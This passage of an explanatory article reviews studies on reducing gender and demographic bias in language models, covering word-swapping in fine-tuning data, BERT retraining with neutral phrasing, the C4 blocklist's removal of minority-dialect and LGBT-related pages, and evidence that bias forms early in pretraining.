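The table gives the results for the largest model. HellaSwag tests common sense, and the BBQ score measures stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions about gender, with 0 as the ideal. For the last two columns, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones. The percentages are the share of gendered words in its completions that were female, calculated from the published representation scores.

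| Llama 3.1 8B (2025 test) | HellaSwag | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Female words, "female" jobs | Female words, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.0% | 64.1 | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| Unedited text | 53.6% | 60.3 | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| Neutral words | 54.9% | 64.1 | 0.155 | 55% | 23% |
| Simple swap | 54.0% | 63.1 | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| Context-aware swap | 54.6% | 62.5 | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

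Models fine-tuned on unedited text and on text edited with the context-aware swap both scored as less biased than the original model on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. The unedited text lowered the bias scores more, so there is no reason to credit the edit. The fine-tuning also caused the loss of common sense. On the two smaller models, the standard bias tests again gave mixed results.

The edits affected the sentence completions. Görge and colleagues describe success on "male" jobs but overcorrection on "female" ones, because the model now used more female words for nurses as well. One would expect this from a pipeline that changes "he" to "she" but never the reverse.

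The context-aware swap looks more effective if stereotyping is measured as the difference between the two sets of jobs. After fine-tuning on unedited text, the largest model's share of female words was 40 percentage points higher for "female" jobs than for "male" ones. With the swap, the gap was 27 points. It also fell from 53 points to 36 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 55 to 30 in the smallest. The swap therefore weakened the link between gender and occupation in all three models, while making them write about women more often overall. These results cover only 20 jobs, and the standard benchmarks did not show the same improvement.

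The models trained on only 18.7 million tokens of edited text, a tiny amount compared with their pretraining data. Görge and colleagues point out that removing stereotypes from such a small set may not make a model unlearn the stereotypes it picked up in pretraining, because the set contains too few examples that contradict them.

### Further training on 100 sentences

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, used far less text and argued that even ten edited examples could reduce bias. They selected passages in which BERT was most confident about one gender, edited the gendered words in three ways, and trained BERT to predict the replacements:

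- "Person" in place of every gendered word.
- Neutral words, so that "he" becomes "they" and "schoolgirl" becomes "schoolkid".
- Phrases that name both genders, so that "he" becomes "he or she" and "boy" becomes "either girl or boy".

The table shows results for 100 Wikipedia passages and for ordinary swapping. The StereoSet score is the percentage of cases in which BERT gives a stereotyped word a higher probability than one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is ideal too. The language score is the percentage in which it gives a meaningful word a higher probability than a meaningless one.

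| Further training (2023, BERT) | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2 |
| Swapped words | 60.0 | 56.1 | 83.5 |
| Neutral words | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6 |
| Phrases with both genders | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7 |

The phrases reduced bias most but did the most damage to BERT's language ability. With only ten examples, they lowered the StereoSet score by just 0.8 points. Neutral words had little effect.

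The researchers tested "person" on 100 examples from StereoSet itself. It brought the CrowS-Pairs score down to 50.6, close to the ideal of 50, but this combines a score of 43.6 on one kind of sentence pair with 61.5 on the other, so biases in opposite directions partly cancelled out. BERT's perplexity also fell to exactly 1.0, which means it predicted the target word with complete certainty, probably because it had just learned to write "person" in every gap.

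Thakur and colleagues did not also train BERT on the unedited passages, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training, as it did in the 2025 study. They also warn against applying their phrases to a whole dataset. "She needs a gynaecologist" would become "Either he or she needs a gynaecologist", and a model pretrained on millions of such sentences would learn medical errors and poor English.

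### Dropping documents instead of editing words

Developers often clean a web corpus by removing whole documents. One example is C4, a web corpus of 156 billion tokens used to train Google's T5 models. Its creators dropped every page that contained a word on a blocklist originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, about 8%, but 21% of the tokens, so the removed documents were longer than average. The researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% were in groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

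Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be dropped than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed documents and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

The list also removed text written by minority groups. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect.

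| Dialect (2021) | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English. These figures are approximate, because the program used to identify dialects was trained on tweets and may misclassify long web pages, but the differences are large. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to work poorly for the groups it leaves out, and they recommend against blocklists.

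These results are not evidence against editing single words, which loses far less text than dropping whole documents. If a page about the law says "Gay couples won the right to marry", a blocklist that includes another word on the page deletes the whole page. Replacing "Gay" with a placeholder keeps the page but hides who won the right, and swapping it for "Straight" makes the sentence false. Editing can therefore still remove or distort what a model learns from the corpus about a minority.

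Görge and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data of 1.5-billion-parameter models made them write less of it but also made them worse at identifying it.

Later filters have side effects too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven of them to recent web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters that keep only text resembling Wikipedia or popular web pages removed more mentions of men, but kept most of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful.

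### Pretraining edits or later training

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found eight ways of filtering pretraining text, such as toxicity classifiers and lists of banned websites. These select, drop or flag text, but none edits demographic words, although the researchers were looking for filters and might have missed edits. They also found that developers had lost interest in filtering harmful text before pretraining and were relying more on later training. Many reports no longer described their filters in detail.

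The model card for *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16*, an open model that NVIDIA released in March 2026, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the measures against bias. It describes these measures only in relation to age and doesn't mention editing demographic words in the pretraining text. It does recommend that developers consider swapping, which it calls counterfactual data augmentation, to correct imbalances in the data. On another page of its catalogue, NVIDIA notes that "male" appears far more often than "female" in two of its web and news datasets.

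The November 2026 study by Yahia and colleagues suggests that waiting until later training to address bias may be too late. They tested more than 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, bias rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly stable through the rest of pretraining and all later stages, including reinforcement learning.

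They also measured how often the words in each stereotype appeared together in the pretraining text. From very early in training, the models tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words co-occurred most. This is the best argument for swapping words in a pretraining corpus, because swapping changes these co-occurrences.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. But their tests measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability to, while later training mostly aims to change what a model writes to users. A chatbot could learn to avoid stereotyped answers without much change in its score on such tests.

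Changing the pretraining data did not reliably reduce bias either. The researchers compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The mixtures differed only in which documents they included, so the study doesn't show whether swapping demographic words would have done better.
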